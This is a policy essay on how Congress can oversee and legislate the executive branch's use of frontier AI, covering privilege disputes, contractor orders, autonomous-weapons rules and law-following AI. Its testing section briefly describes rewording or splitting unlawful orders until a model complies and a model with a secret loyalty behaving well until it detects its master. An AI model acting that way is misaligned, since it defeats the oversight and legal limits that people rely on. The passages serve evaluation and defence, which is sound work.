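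Executive privilege is the president's claim to keep some executive communications from Congress and the courts. Its main justification is that advisers speak more frankly when they expect their advice to stay private. The claim is strongest for the president's own discussions with close advisers and weaker for debate inside an agency. The federal appeals court in Washington requires a congressional committee to show that privileged presidential communications are "demonstrably critical" to its work. The privilege belongs to the government, and only the president or someone he authorises can invoke it. Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser, ignored a subpoena because he believed the privilege covered him. A court held that his belief was no excuse and upheld his conviction.

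On 10 August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that the privilege can also cover some communications with "private advisers". A company executive who advises the president on AI might qualify. It is less clear how the privilege applies to a president's conversations with a model. The usual reason for protecting advice is that advisers are more candid when they expect secrecy, which doesn't apply to a model's replies. There is a stronger case for protecting the president's prompts, because they could reveal what he was considering.

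### Who may know about secret programmes

Members of Congress need no security clearance, though their staff do. By law, the president must keep the intelligence committees of both chambers informed of intelligence activities. He must also approve any covert action (an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American role) in a written document called a finding. In extraordinary circumstances he may limit access to the finding to eight members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He must give reasons for the restriction and send the other committee members a general description. After 180 days he must either let them see the finding or justify the restriction again. The Defense Department can likewise limit information about its most sensitive programmes to the chairs and senior minority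 members of the defence committees.

These rules were written for foreign operations and are poorly suited to detecting entrenchment. The law forbids any covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, so a president who secretly used AI against domestic opponents could not lawfully approve this as a covert action. He would have no finding to show the eight leaders, so a committee can infer very little about domestic AI use from the fact that they have not been notified.

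Leaders who receive a secret briefing can object to the president, ask questions and try to cut off money through the classified parts of a spending bill, but they may not share what they learn with colleagues or the public. In July 2003, after a briefing on a surveillance programme that included Americans' communications, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He complained that he could not evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope, and the public did not learn of the programme until a newspaper exposed it in 2005. Most members briefed on a frontier model would also lack the expertise to evaluate it, so they should insist on bringing a specialist with a security clearance.

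The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. But a chamber can still punish a member who reveals secrets. Either intelligence committee can also vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide.

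The intelligence committees grew out of an investigation. In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an investigative committee, which Senator Frank Church of Idaho chaired. Over roughly 15 months it interviewed about 800 people and collected 110,000 pages of documents. It found that the FBI had worked to disrupt lawful political groups, that the CIA had opened private mail, and that the National Security Agency had received copies of international telegrams from American telegraph companies for decades. The committee published its findings on the telegrams and on plots to assassinate foreign leaders despite the Ford administration's objections.

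Church's committee recommended a permanent successor because the abuses had continued for decades while no one in Congress had the job of looking for them. The Senate created its intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress required the government to seek warrants from a special court for national-security wiretaps inside the country. The inquiry had advantages that a present-day committee may lack, because Watergate had just weakened the presidency and Ford was willing to bargain over access. A committee today could more easily copy its method, which was to read original files instead of relying on officials' summaries and to question the companies as well as the agencies. When a House subcommittee investigated the telegraph companies in 1976, the Ford administration asserted executive privilege to stop one of them from providing information, but company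 executives testified anyway.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can tell a committee which document to ask for. Two federal statutes protect employees of contractors and subcontractors who take certain concerns to a member of Congress or a committee's staff. These concerns include a breach of law or an abuse of authority connected with a contract, and a specific danger to public safety, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*. An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from inside, and can later go to court for reinstatement and back pay. No company policy or confidentiality agreement can waive these rights.

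Neither statute applies to the intelligence agencies. An engineer who sees a model used for illegal surveillance under an immigration contract can go straight to a committee with this protection, but an engineer on a CIA contract has to report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has a week to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine after the Office of Legal Counsel advised that it did not qualify. The committees received it about a month after the inspector general had sent it to the director, and only after its existence had become public.

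Even employees with whistleblower protection are not allowed to give classified documents to committee staff who lack clearance. A committee that wants such disclosures should publish a secure way to contact it and name the cleared staff who will respond. Whistleblowers tend to know only one part of a programme, so their accounts are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for estimating how common a practice is.

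### The contractor order of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting*. It requires all federal contractors and subcontractors to immediately tell the White House and the agency they work for about any congressional request, including those already pending, concerning their "communications or work with the executive branch". They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency has determined to be privileged.

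A company that disobeys may lose its contracts, and the government may bar it from new ones. These penalties are not automatic, because the order requires agencies only to "consider whether to take all appropriate actions, consistent with applicable law", as quoted by Mayer Brown. The order is also not self-executing, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026), so agencies have to inform their contractors and require compliance, probably through new contract clauses.

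Much of the order's effect comes from its omissions. It does not define a congressional request, and National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* concludes that an informal question from a single member could count. It sets no deadline for officials to decide whether something is privileged. MeriTalk reports that lawyers at Arnold & Porter are unsure whether the order covers talks about export licences or policy. If it does, a developer would have to warn the White House before telling Congress about the Commerce Department's letters or the early-access scheme. The order also covers subcontractors, so the duty applies to a model developer whose product the government uses through Palantir.

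The administration argues that the order protects confidentiality. FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* quotes the order's warning that agencies "will be chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors" if they cannot count on secrecy. The order also says uncoordinated answers duplicate legal work. In a fact sheet quoted in AP's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House*, the White House accused some congressional leaders of "harassing private companies". The administration's argument is partly sound, because a privilege would protect little if a supplier could hand over the president's confidential messages before he could object. Notice is also an established practice, and Holland & Knight identify only the threatened penalties as new.

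Critics reply that the order goes far beyond protecting a privilege. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called it "blatantly unlawful" and compared it to an interoffice memo with no force in federal law. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that it is clearly unconstitutional. She also noted that whistleblower law protects employees who speak up but not a company that loses its contracts for answering Congress. The critics' case is strongest against the duty to notify, which covers all of a contractor's government work, privileged or not, and gives the White House early warning of every line of inquiry. The order also lets an agency declare a document privileged, though the Washington appeals court has held that only the president has this power.

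Raskin is right that an executive order cannot cancel a subpoena, but that may matter little to a company whose largest customer is the government. The company can lose a contract within weeks, whereas a contempt case takes months or years. If companies delay their answers to stay on good terms with the White House, the order can succeed without a court ever upholding it. A sign of this would be several companies replying that they are awaiting instructions.

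When Steptoe's *New Executive Order Puts Federal Contractors At The Center Of Congressional Oversight* (2026) appeared on 2 December, the White House budget office had not yet issued the guidance the order requires. Steptoe thought litigation was highly likely but did not report any.

### A worked example: the rules in a classified contract

Suppose that in January 2027 a House committee asks an AI company for the usage rules in its classified contract with the Defense Department. The committee wants to know what the military may use the model for and which of the company's public restrictions do not apply. The request has a clear legislative purpose, since Congress could set such limits by law.

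The company first has to decide whether to notify the White House. It probably will, even if its contract does not yet require this, because it could lose future work by staying silent. Officials could then withhold the rules on grounds of classification or privilege, and the committee should make them say which they rely on. Classification limits who may read a document and where. The company cannot release classified terms by itself, but the department can let members and cleared staff read them in a secure room. Privilege would keep the document from members altogether. That claim looks weak for the final rules, which both sides signed and which are not advice to anyone. It is stronger for emails in which officials debated what to demand. The committee should ask for the signed terms first and leave any dispute over the emails for later.

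If no answer comes, the chair can issue a subpoena. The company can hand over the rules and risk losing its contracts, refuse and risk contempt, or appear and explain that officials have told it to withhold them. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) warns that the company must at least appear, and that the order does not protect it from a contempt charge. The Justice Department could also sue the company to stop it from complying, as it did in 1976 after a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T's records of national-security wiretaps. The appeals court in that case declined to choose between Congress and the executive branch and sent them back to negotiate.

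Congress can respond to a refusal in four ways.

| Route | Who has to act | What it achieves | A past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The chamber votes, then a US attorney decides whether to prosecute | Up to a year in jail, but no documents | A jury convicted Navarro 19 months after his subpoena, and he never testified to the committee |
| Senate lawsuit | The full Senate authorises it, then a court rules | An order to comply | Backpage, a classified-ads website: ten months from subpoena to order |
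| House lawsuit | The House authorises it, then a court rules | An order to comply, if the court accepts that the House may sue | Don McGahn, a former White House counsel: over 25 months from subpoena to testimony |
| Inherent contempt | The chamber itself | Detention until the witness complies | Neither chamber has detained anyone since the 1930s |

The first route, prosecution for contempt, depends on the administration that ordered the withholding. The Office of Legal Counsel has long held that prosecutors cannot charge officials who withhold information at the president's direction. Holland & Knight observes that none of the office's opinions extends this protection to private contractors. Steptoe doubts that the present Justice Department would prosecute a company for following the White House's instructions, but a later one could. Prosecutors have five years to bring a contempt charge,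 so if a company refused in March 2027, its executives could be charged until March 2032 unless the president pardoned them.

The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed McGahn on 22 April 2019 over the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. He obeyed Trump's instruction not to appear, and the committee sued. Courts ruled alternately for and against the committee until it settled with the next administration. McGahn testified behind closed doors on 4 June 2021, 774 days after the subpoena. At that pace, the AI company would answer in mid-April 2029. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, in this case on 3 January 2029, and the president's term ends 17 days later.

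McGahn's case may overstate the delay for an AI contractor. Trump's lawyers claimed that McGahn, as a close presidential adviser, was absolutely immune from having to testify, an argument a company can't make. The Backpage case went faster, but no president had tried to stop it. When Trump sued to keep his accountants, Mazars, from giving his financial records to the House, the dispute lasted from April 2019 to September 2022. The length of a dispute over an AI contractor will probably depend on how hard the White House resists.

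Even the Backpage timetable is slow for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on an index that combines many tests, and the median top model has held first place for about seven weeks. McGahn's 774 days were almost sixteen times as long, and the ten months in the Backpage case about six times. A committee that asks how officials use one named model may win its case but get the answer long after they have retired that model.

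Usage rules often outlast the model they were written for, so the committee should request the terms that govern every model supplied under the contract, including all amendments and exceptions and their dates. It should also require the company to send later changes as they are made. While the subpoena is in dispute, members can seek the same rules from the department, question former employees, and withhold part of the programme's money until they have read the rules.

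## Which limits to write into law

Once a committee has read the terms on which officials use a frontier model, it can decide which limits belong in statute. The same limit can appear in a company's usage policy, a contract, a Pentagon directive or an act of Congress, and its strength depends on who can withdraw it.

### Who can withdraw a limit

A company can change its usage policy whenever it likes. A contract binds both sides, but they can agree to amend it, and the government can usually end it early and buy from a competitor. A department's leaders can rewrite its directives, and a president can revoke a memorandum or an executive order. None of these changes needs a vote in Congress. A statute stays in force until it expires, a court strikes it down or Congress repeals it. It can carry criminal penalties, and it binds later presidents as well as the one who signed it.

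A president may not have to announce that he has dropped a limit set by executive order. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed conclusions from secret Office of Legal Counsel opinions on surveillance. One conclusion was that a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it, because he has in effect modified or waived it. The public could still read the original order and assume that it applied.

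The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive, not a statute, and Forethought warns that the department could rescind the directive at any point. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a commander can assess the area, decide to send the weapon and then let it operate by itself. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before its use in operations. The deputy secretary can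 waive these reviews for "urgent military need".

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Secretary of War Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and requires a review every year. There is a good case for an update, since NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific tests for it. But Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked what Hegseth would do if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

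Congress has only a right to be told about changes to the directive. The NDAA for 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change. If the department met its September deadline, it owed them a briefing by 3 October. Members who dislike the new version would have to pass a law to restore the old one.

### What "any lawful use" permits

In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Such a clause lets officials use a model for anything that Congress, the Constitution or a treaty does not forbid, even if the supplier's own policies would restrict it. If Congress has not legislated on a practice, the clause usually permits it.

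The questions O'Keefe lists as unsettled include what these clauses allow and who decides. In practice the department's own lawyers decide first. A supplier that thinks they are wrong can object, but NSPM-11 leaves it little power to act on the objection. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must bar vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Departments must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. Waivers last at most a year, and officials must report them to two of the president's advisers. If a committee wants to see the waivers, the law should require officials to report them to the committee too.

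The military has a sound argument for these terms. A commander cannot depend on a system that a company executive might switch off during an operation, and voters did not choose that executive. But if suppliers should not set the limits, the legislature has to, or the executive branch will be the only judge of its own conduct. NSPM-11 is not a substitute for legislation. It requires AI use to respect civil liberties, but the surveillance it prohibits is already illegal.

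### The House and Senate defence bills

The NDAA is the most likely vehicle for such limits because Congress passes one every year. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own bill in June, but a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July and the full Senate had not taken it up by mid-November.

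| Subject | House bill | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The department must update its policy, including the directive, within a year of enactment | The directive's review process becomes law, with criteria for testing |
| Human control | The policy must "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and identify who authorises, supervises and ends it | Staff must "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment"; operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control |
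| Nuclear launch | Published summaries mention no ban | AI may not make any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" |
| Domestic surveillance | Published summaries mention no limit | Some protections, less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills |
| Failures | A programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

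The House text lets the Pentagon write most of the rules, so a later secretary could rewrite them within the bill's outline. The word "existing" also weakens the text, because the policy only has to preserve the responsibility commanders already have. The Senate text is much stronger. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that under it, systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which investigators would need after an unlawful strike. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

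The committee took most of its language from a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, and substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had separate bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2 June bill would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting. The committee's text does not, so an AI system could help choose the targets and advise the president to fire, as long as a person made the decision to launch.

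Neither bill's standard of human control was written to address coups. A general who sends armed drones against the legislature is exercising human judgement and may take full responsibility for the result. Forethought suggests limits to address this danger: a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command, a requirement that several people authorise its use, and geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a set area. Congress could add these limits to the Senate's framework without lowering the framework's standards for use abroad.

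A law's definitions matter as much as its standards. The directive covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets by themselves and excludes cyber weapons. A standalone Senate bill, S. 4697, applies to a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. The "or" means the bill covers a weapon that only identifies targets, but software such as Maven might still be excluded because it doesn't count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close that gap by treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. Drafters should therefore test any definition on systems already in use.

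The NDAA for 2026 shows how a threshold can exclude systems that need oversight. It requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year and leaves out systems still in research or testing. A powerful model reserved for a secretary and twenty aides would fall outside the definition, even though Davidson and his co-authors worry about this kind of exclusive access. The act also created a committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach human-level general intelligence. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027.

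By 17 November, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise on the 2027 bill. Greenberg Traurig notes that both versions expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Reed, who co-wrote the stronger text, is in line to chair the Senate committee after that date, so he could lead the work there if it restarts. The president could still veto any bill that Congress passes.

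### The gap left by purchased data

The NDAA mainly governs the armed forces, so it would do little about surveillance by the FBI or the immigration agencies. Even within the Pentagon, a ban on "unlawful" surveillance would miss one of the most useful methods, which is buying location records from data brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company, but officials have argued that agencies don't need one to buy similar records that brokers collect from apps. The Defense Department's intelligence manual treats information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

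In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it had allowed searches of Americans' purchased location data five times in two and a half years. The need for human approval and labour kept that number low. An AI system could run such searches continuously and combine the results with other records. O'Keefe imagines a system that merges purchased data with camera footage and mortgage applications, all lawfully obtained, to identify possible crimes and recommend whom to prosecute.

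The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying many kinds of records that they need a court's permission to demand. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill because it would have barred American agencies from buying data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. That objection is fair, but a foreign government cannot use the data to prosecute Americans at home.

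A ban on purchases also wouldn't cover the data that agencies already hold, so Congress needs a second rule, against combining records on people in the United States to build profiles of them without a warrant or a specific suspicion. The rule should apply wherever the records came from, with narrow exceptions for emergencies such as a kidnapping. Congress could put it in the NDAA or in the yearly bill for the intelligence agencies, which Forethought identifies as another bill that has to pass. Covering the FBI's criminal work and the immigration agencies would probably require a separate law.

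### How law-following AI would work

A prohibition still depends on someone to obey it. In a 2025 paper, O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed law-following AI, which would refuse an illegal order even if every official involved wanted to carry it out. Forethought lists the main questions the proposal leaves open: which laws the system should follow, how it should judge whether an act would break them, and where the law should require such systems.

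A statute could require the government's AI models to obey the Constitution, federal criminal law, the law of war, court orders, and the statutes that restrict the agency using the model. For the army, those statutes would include the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars regular troops from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. Requiring models to obey all laws would be unworkable. Spying abroad breaks the law of the country where it happens, so an intelligence agency could not use a model that obeyed every legal system. American law also contains thousands of minor offences, and some rules conflict.

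Most of these laws apply to people. A model cannot commit a crime that requires a guilty mind unless the law recognises that it has one. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore argue that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights. A simpler rule would require the developer to make the model refuse any act that would be illegal for a human official with the same information.

It is harder to set a rule for orders whose legality is in doubt. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A model that applied the same presumption would refuse an order to shoot prisoners but carry out most orders that lawyers would argue over. One that refused whenever it had a doubt would refuse too often to be useful. A model could instead act on orders that are clearly lawful, refuse those that are clearly unlawful,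 and send the rest to a named legal officer with a record of its doubts. The more harm an order could do, the less doubt it should take for the model to stop. It could draft a legally questionable memo that a court can review later, but it should stop before helping to detain a member of Congress.

If the model must accept any opinion from the department's lawyers, a president can get around the limits by obtaining the opinion he needs. But if the model may reject every opinion, its developer ends up deciding, through training, questions that belong to courts and elected officials. Congress could let the model rely on official opinions in ordinary disputes, but only after the responsible committees have received them. No opinion could authorize a few specified acts. A final court order should override both the lawyers and the model.

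Whether an order is lawful sometimes depends on facts that a model cannot check. Suppose a president declares an insurrection and orders AI-controlled drones to patrol a city. The Insurrection Act is an exception to the limits on domestic use of troops, so the order may be lawful if there is an insurrection. The model has only the information officials give it, which may be false. Requiring someone outside the chain of command, such as the state's governor or a judge, to confirm the facts would help more than giving the model better legal training.

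To test compliance, examiners can write pairs of orders that differ in one legally important fact. One order might ask for the location of a suspect named in a warrant, and the other for the location of a journalist not named in any warrant. Examiners should count both the unlawful orders a model obeys and the lawful orders it refuses, because a model that always refuses or always obeys would score perfectly on one of the two measures. They should also swap the parties and names of the people involved, forge authorisations, and split an illegal task into harmless-looking steps. They need to test the version that officials actually use, and test it again after every update.

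Passing such tests gives limited assurance. If a model refuses all of 3,000 unlawful test orders, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000 (a standard approximation, three divided by the number of tests), but only if real orders resemble the test orders. Someone plotting to misuse the model can keep rewording an order until the model complies, and a model with a secret loyalty may behave well until it detects the person it serves. Forethought considers current methods of measuring lawfulness inadequate.

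Even a model that followed the law perfectly would obey bad laws and use loopholes. O'Keefe concedes that his proposal has this limit, because the law will always have gaps and clever systems will be good at finding them. A law-following model asked to track protest organisers with purchased location data might correctly conclude that no statute forbids it. Partly for this reason, he also wants Congress to designate certain government functions as Protected Use Cases, in which officials could normally deploy an AI system only after Congress had approved it.

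### Published rules and a ban on helping a coup

AI companies already write model specifications, or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. Forethought wants researchers to design and stress-test versions for government use. Congress could require each supplier to publish the rules for any model it sells to an agency, and require officials to report every exception to a committee. Outsiders could then compare the rules with the model's behavior, and a company could not quietly remove a refusal for one customer. An executive order already requires government models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, so there is a precedent for regulating how they behave.

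An enemy who knew exactly when a targeting system would not fire could stage those conditions, so rules for combat could go to the committees in a classified annex. Rules on elections, domestic surveillance and the use of force at home could stay public, because officials have much less reason to keep them secret from the citizens they affect.

Forethought also suggests a minimal requirement that government models not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that compliance would be difficult to assess. For example, when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, he said he was protecting the constitutional order, and then troops entered the National Assembly. A model given only the general principle might have accepted his account.

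A list of forbidden acts would be harder to misuse than a general principle. The statute could require the model to refuse to help anyone stop a legislature from meeting, detain legislators or judges to keep them from their duties, falsify a vote count, or keep an official in office after his term ends. The list will have gaps, so the statute should also keep the general principle. Neither the list nor the principle would catch gradual entrenchment, since an official can pursue it without committing any of these acts.

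### When a system refuses in combat

Military planners fear that a system built to refuse will do so at the wrong moment. An air-defence system has seconds to respond to a missile, and an enemy may jam its link to a legal officer. If a model wrongly classifies a strike as illegal, soldiers may die. Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

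The objection is strong against requiring a model to refuse every doubtful order. The law of war prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and experienced lawyers disagree about how to apply that test in real cases. In such cases, a model should warn the commander, record the warning and leave the decision to them. But commanders already accept limits on weapons in combat. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the Pentagon's rules require operators to follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement.

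The argument is much weaker against limits on domestic use. A drone that will not fire inside the United States without authorisation from two separate offices would work just as well over a foreign battlefield. The offices could agree in advance on procedures for the rare attack at home, such as a hijacked aircraft. Designers can also put most legal checks at the planning stage, before anyone is under fire, and let operators take manual control if the software fails, as the Senate bill would require. Manual control weakens the protection because a plotter could use it too, but he would need people willing to operate the weapons.

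### Waivers and secret legal opinions

Almost every limit on the armed forces has an exception for emergencies, which would-be autocrats often declare. The NDAA for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the autonomous weapons directive. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the system and the expected duration, though a classified annex may add details. This notice is useful against slow abuse but would come far too late for a coup, given that South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours.

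The Senate bill does not mention the directive's waiver, and Basumallik and his colleagues think it unclear whether the waiver would survive. Congress should settle this in the text, because otherwise the department's lawyers may assume that the old exception continues. Basumallik and his colleagues also suggest requiring a new notice when officials extend a waiver, and a one- or two-year expiry date for detailed rules that might become outdated. But a president who dislikes a limit with an expiry date only has to block its renewal. Expiry dates suit technical test standards better than a ban on using AI against a legislature.

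A waiver should end after a few days unless Congress votes to continue it. If a waiver instead lasted until Congress voted to stop it, the president could veto that vote. Repeated extensions of a "temporary" waiver are a sign that it has replaced the rule in practice. The law should allow no waiver for domestic use of autonomous weapons or for the listed acts against the constitutional order.

Secret legal opinions can deprive a statute of much of its effect without any waiver. In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that physical pain amounted to torture under federal law only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The public did not see the opinion until someone leaked it in June 2004, and the office then withdrew it. For almost two years, Congress could not read the interpretation of the statute that officials were using.

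An AI statute should therefore require the executive to give the responsible committees any opinion that interprets its limits, classified or not, before officials act on it. It should also define the words most likely to be disputed, such as "surveillance", "human judgment" and "emergency". A president might still claim that a limit interferes with his powers as commander in chief. When George W. Bush signed a ban on cruel treatment of detainees in December 2005, he stated that he would interpret it consistently with those powers. Committees should read any statement a president issues when signing an AI limit as closely as the law itself, because it may be the only public warning that he does not intend to follow the limit.

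## How to require approval before a system is deployed

Rules written in advance cover only the misuses that legislators thought of. Legislators can close some of that gap by barring the executive from deploying any AI system until they have voted to approve it. O'Keefe proposed a version of this for the US government in May 2026. He argues that Congress could never foresee all the design choices that make a government system safe or dangerous, but that its members can judge a specific system from its description and test results. He compares this to a confirmation hearing, where senators weigh a nominee's record and character even though no statute defines good character.

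### From a ban to a specific permission

Congress would begin by listing the Protected Use Cases, the government functions in which officials may not use AI without its approval. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment. He looks for functions where abuse would threaten the constitutional order and remedies would come too late. For example, a candidate wrongly charged in September may lose the election even if a court later clears them. Tax audits, which he does not name, would also be a good choice, since Richard Nixon's White House tried to use them against his enemies.

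The statute would then ban AI in those functions by default, with two exemptions. The first covers narrow tools, which O'Keefe thinks are unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. A program that only reads number plates might qualify. But an agency could link a dozen such tools into a system that does an investigator's whole job, so the exemption should depend on what the combined system can do.

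The other exemption covers testing and development, because an agency can't describe a system to Congress until it has built one. O'Keefe proposes funding prototypes generously, so that companies take part even though Congress may reject the product. During development, the agency would brief the responsible committees and ask which tests they want to see.

When the system is ready, the president sends Congress a detailed proposal. The two branches negotiate, and Congress passes an ordinary law that permits this deployment and keeps the ban on every other system. The law can name who may operate the system and for what purpose, require regular reports and set an end date. For the riskiest systems, O'Keefe would let a breach of any safeguard void the whole approval.

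Software can change after legislators approve it, so the law also has to control updates. O'Keefe proposes that the law expressly allow changes that maintain core functions, improve the interface or strengthen cybersecurity, and forbid officials to adapt the system for riskier uses. Congress could permit a small deployment first and enlarge it later. Replacing the underlying model is harder to regulate, because a new model may behave differently across all the system's tasks, but leading models are overtaken within weeks and Congress can't pass an act for each one. The law could let the agency switch models if the new one passes the same tests, at thresholds the law sets, and the committees get the results before the switch. A new source of data should need a new vote, because it changes whom the system can watch.

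O'Keefe cites the Posse Comitatus Act as a precedent for the basic structure, since it also sets a ban and leaves Congress to make exceptions. He bases the penalties on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Employees who wilfully broke the AI ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

A knowing and wilful breach of the Antideficiency Act can bring two years in prison, but nobody is known to have been prosecuted. The act works mainly because budget officers refuse to approve spending that would violate it and agencies must report violations to Congress. Companies may take the AI penalties more seriously than officials do, because a company expects to outlast the administration and the ban would give its lawyers a reason to refuse an official's request.

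### What happened when Congress tried this in 2003

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, a programme to search combined public and private databases for signs of terrorism. The Senate unanimously adopted an amendment to restrain it, according to the amendment's sponsor (Wyden (2003), in *Intelligence Authorization*). InternetNews' *Budget Panel Bans Funding for Data Mining Program* reported that the final budget bill banned any use of the programme against US citizens without specific congressional approval. The text in EPIC's *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)* would also stop research funding after 90 days unless Congress received a report on the programme.

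Such a condition can be strict. A Senate bill that July, printed in the Congressional Record (2003), required both "a specific authorization by law" and a specific appropriation, so officials could not treat general intelligence funding as approval.

Critics thought Congress had moved too soon. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should not Prematurely Short-Circuit the Total Information Awareness Program* argued that the research was at an early stage and might give agencies a safe way to find terrorists. O'Keefe's exemption for testing partly answers this complaint, because it would let researchers find out what a system does before Congress votes on it.

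Congress never held that vote for Total Information Awareness. In September 2003 it ended the programme's funding, and the text quoted by beSpacific extended the cut to "any successor program". But according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), the same provision authorised analysis tools for "counterterrorism foreign intelligence", as described in a classified annex. Officials could deploy these tools only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens. In 2006 the National Journal reported that parts of the old programme had moved to the National Security Agency under new names.

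Congress had knowingly approved an exemption, so this was not simple evasion. But the public could not read what it had approved, and the new names made it harder to tell what had survived.

### An automated system for finding crimes

O'Keefe's main example is a system that would look for crimes by combining purchased data, camera footage, mortgage applications, intelligence and material from the internet. It would obtain warrants for more information before deciding whether to recommend prosecution. He expects it to find thousands of crimes that nobody knew about.

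An AI system that searches for crimes could be both useful and dangerous, because many of the crimes it found would be real. If many people have misstated something on a form, whoever chooses which forms to check can find a charge against almost any group. Law-following AI would not prevent this, because each check might be lawful. Defendants also rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out, so O'Keefe wants Congress to examine the system before anyone is charged.

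The proposal to Congress would include a technical description of the system, its safeguards and the test results. For a system this powerful, a committee should ask for more detail.

| Part of the proposal | What the Justice Department should supply |
|---|---|
| The system | Model versions, standing instructions, and every data source with the legal basis for using it |
| Purpose | A list of offences, such as bank fraud above a set sum, instead of "federal crimes" |
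| Users | Who can run the system, change its instructions or search for a named person |
| Human decisions | Who checks each match, applies for the warrant and signs the charge, and how much time they have |
| Test results | All results for the version officials will use, including failures and false accusations |
| Oversight | Logs that the department cannot alter, with access for cleared committee staff |
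| Changes and expiry | Permitted updates, changes that need another vote, and an end date |

Congress can approve the system with limits. It could let the department use the system to find bank fraud in two of the 94 federal court districts, but refuse to let the system apply for warrants. It could also forbid searches for a named person unless investigators already have an open case.

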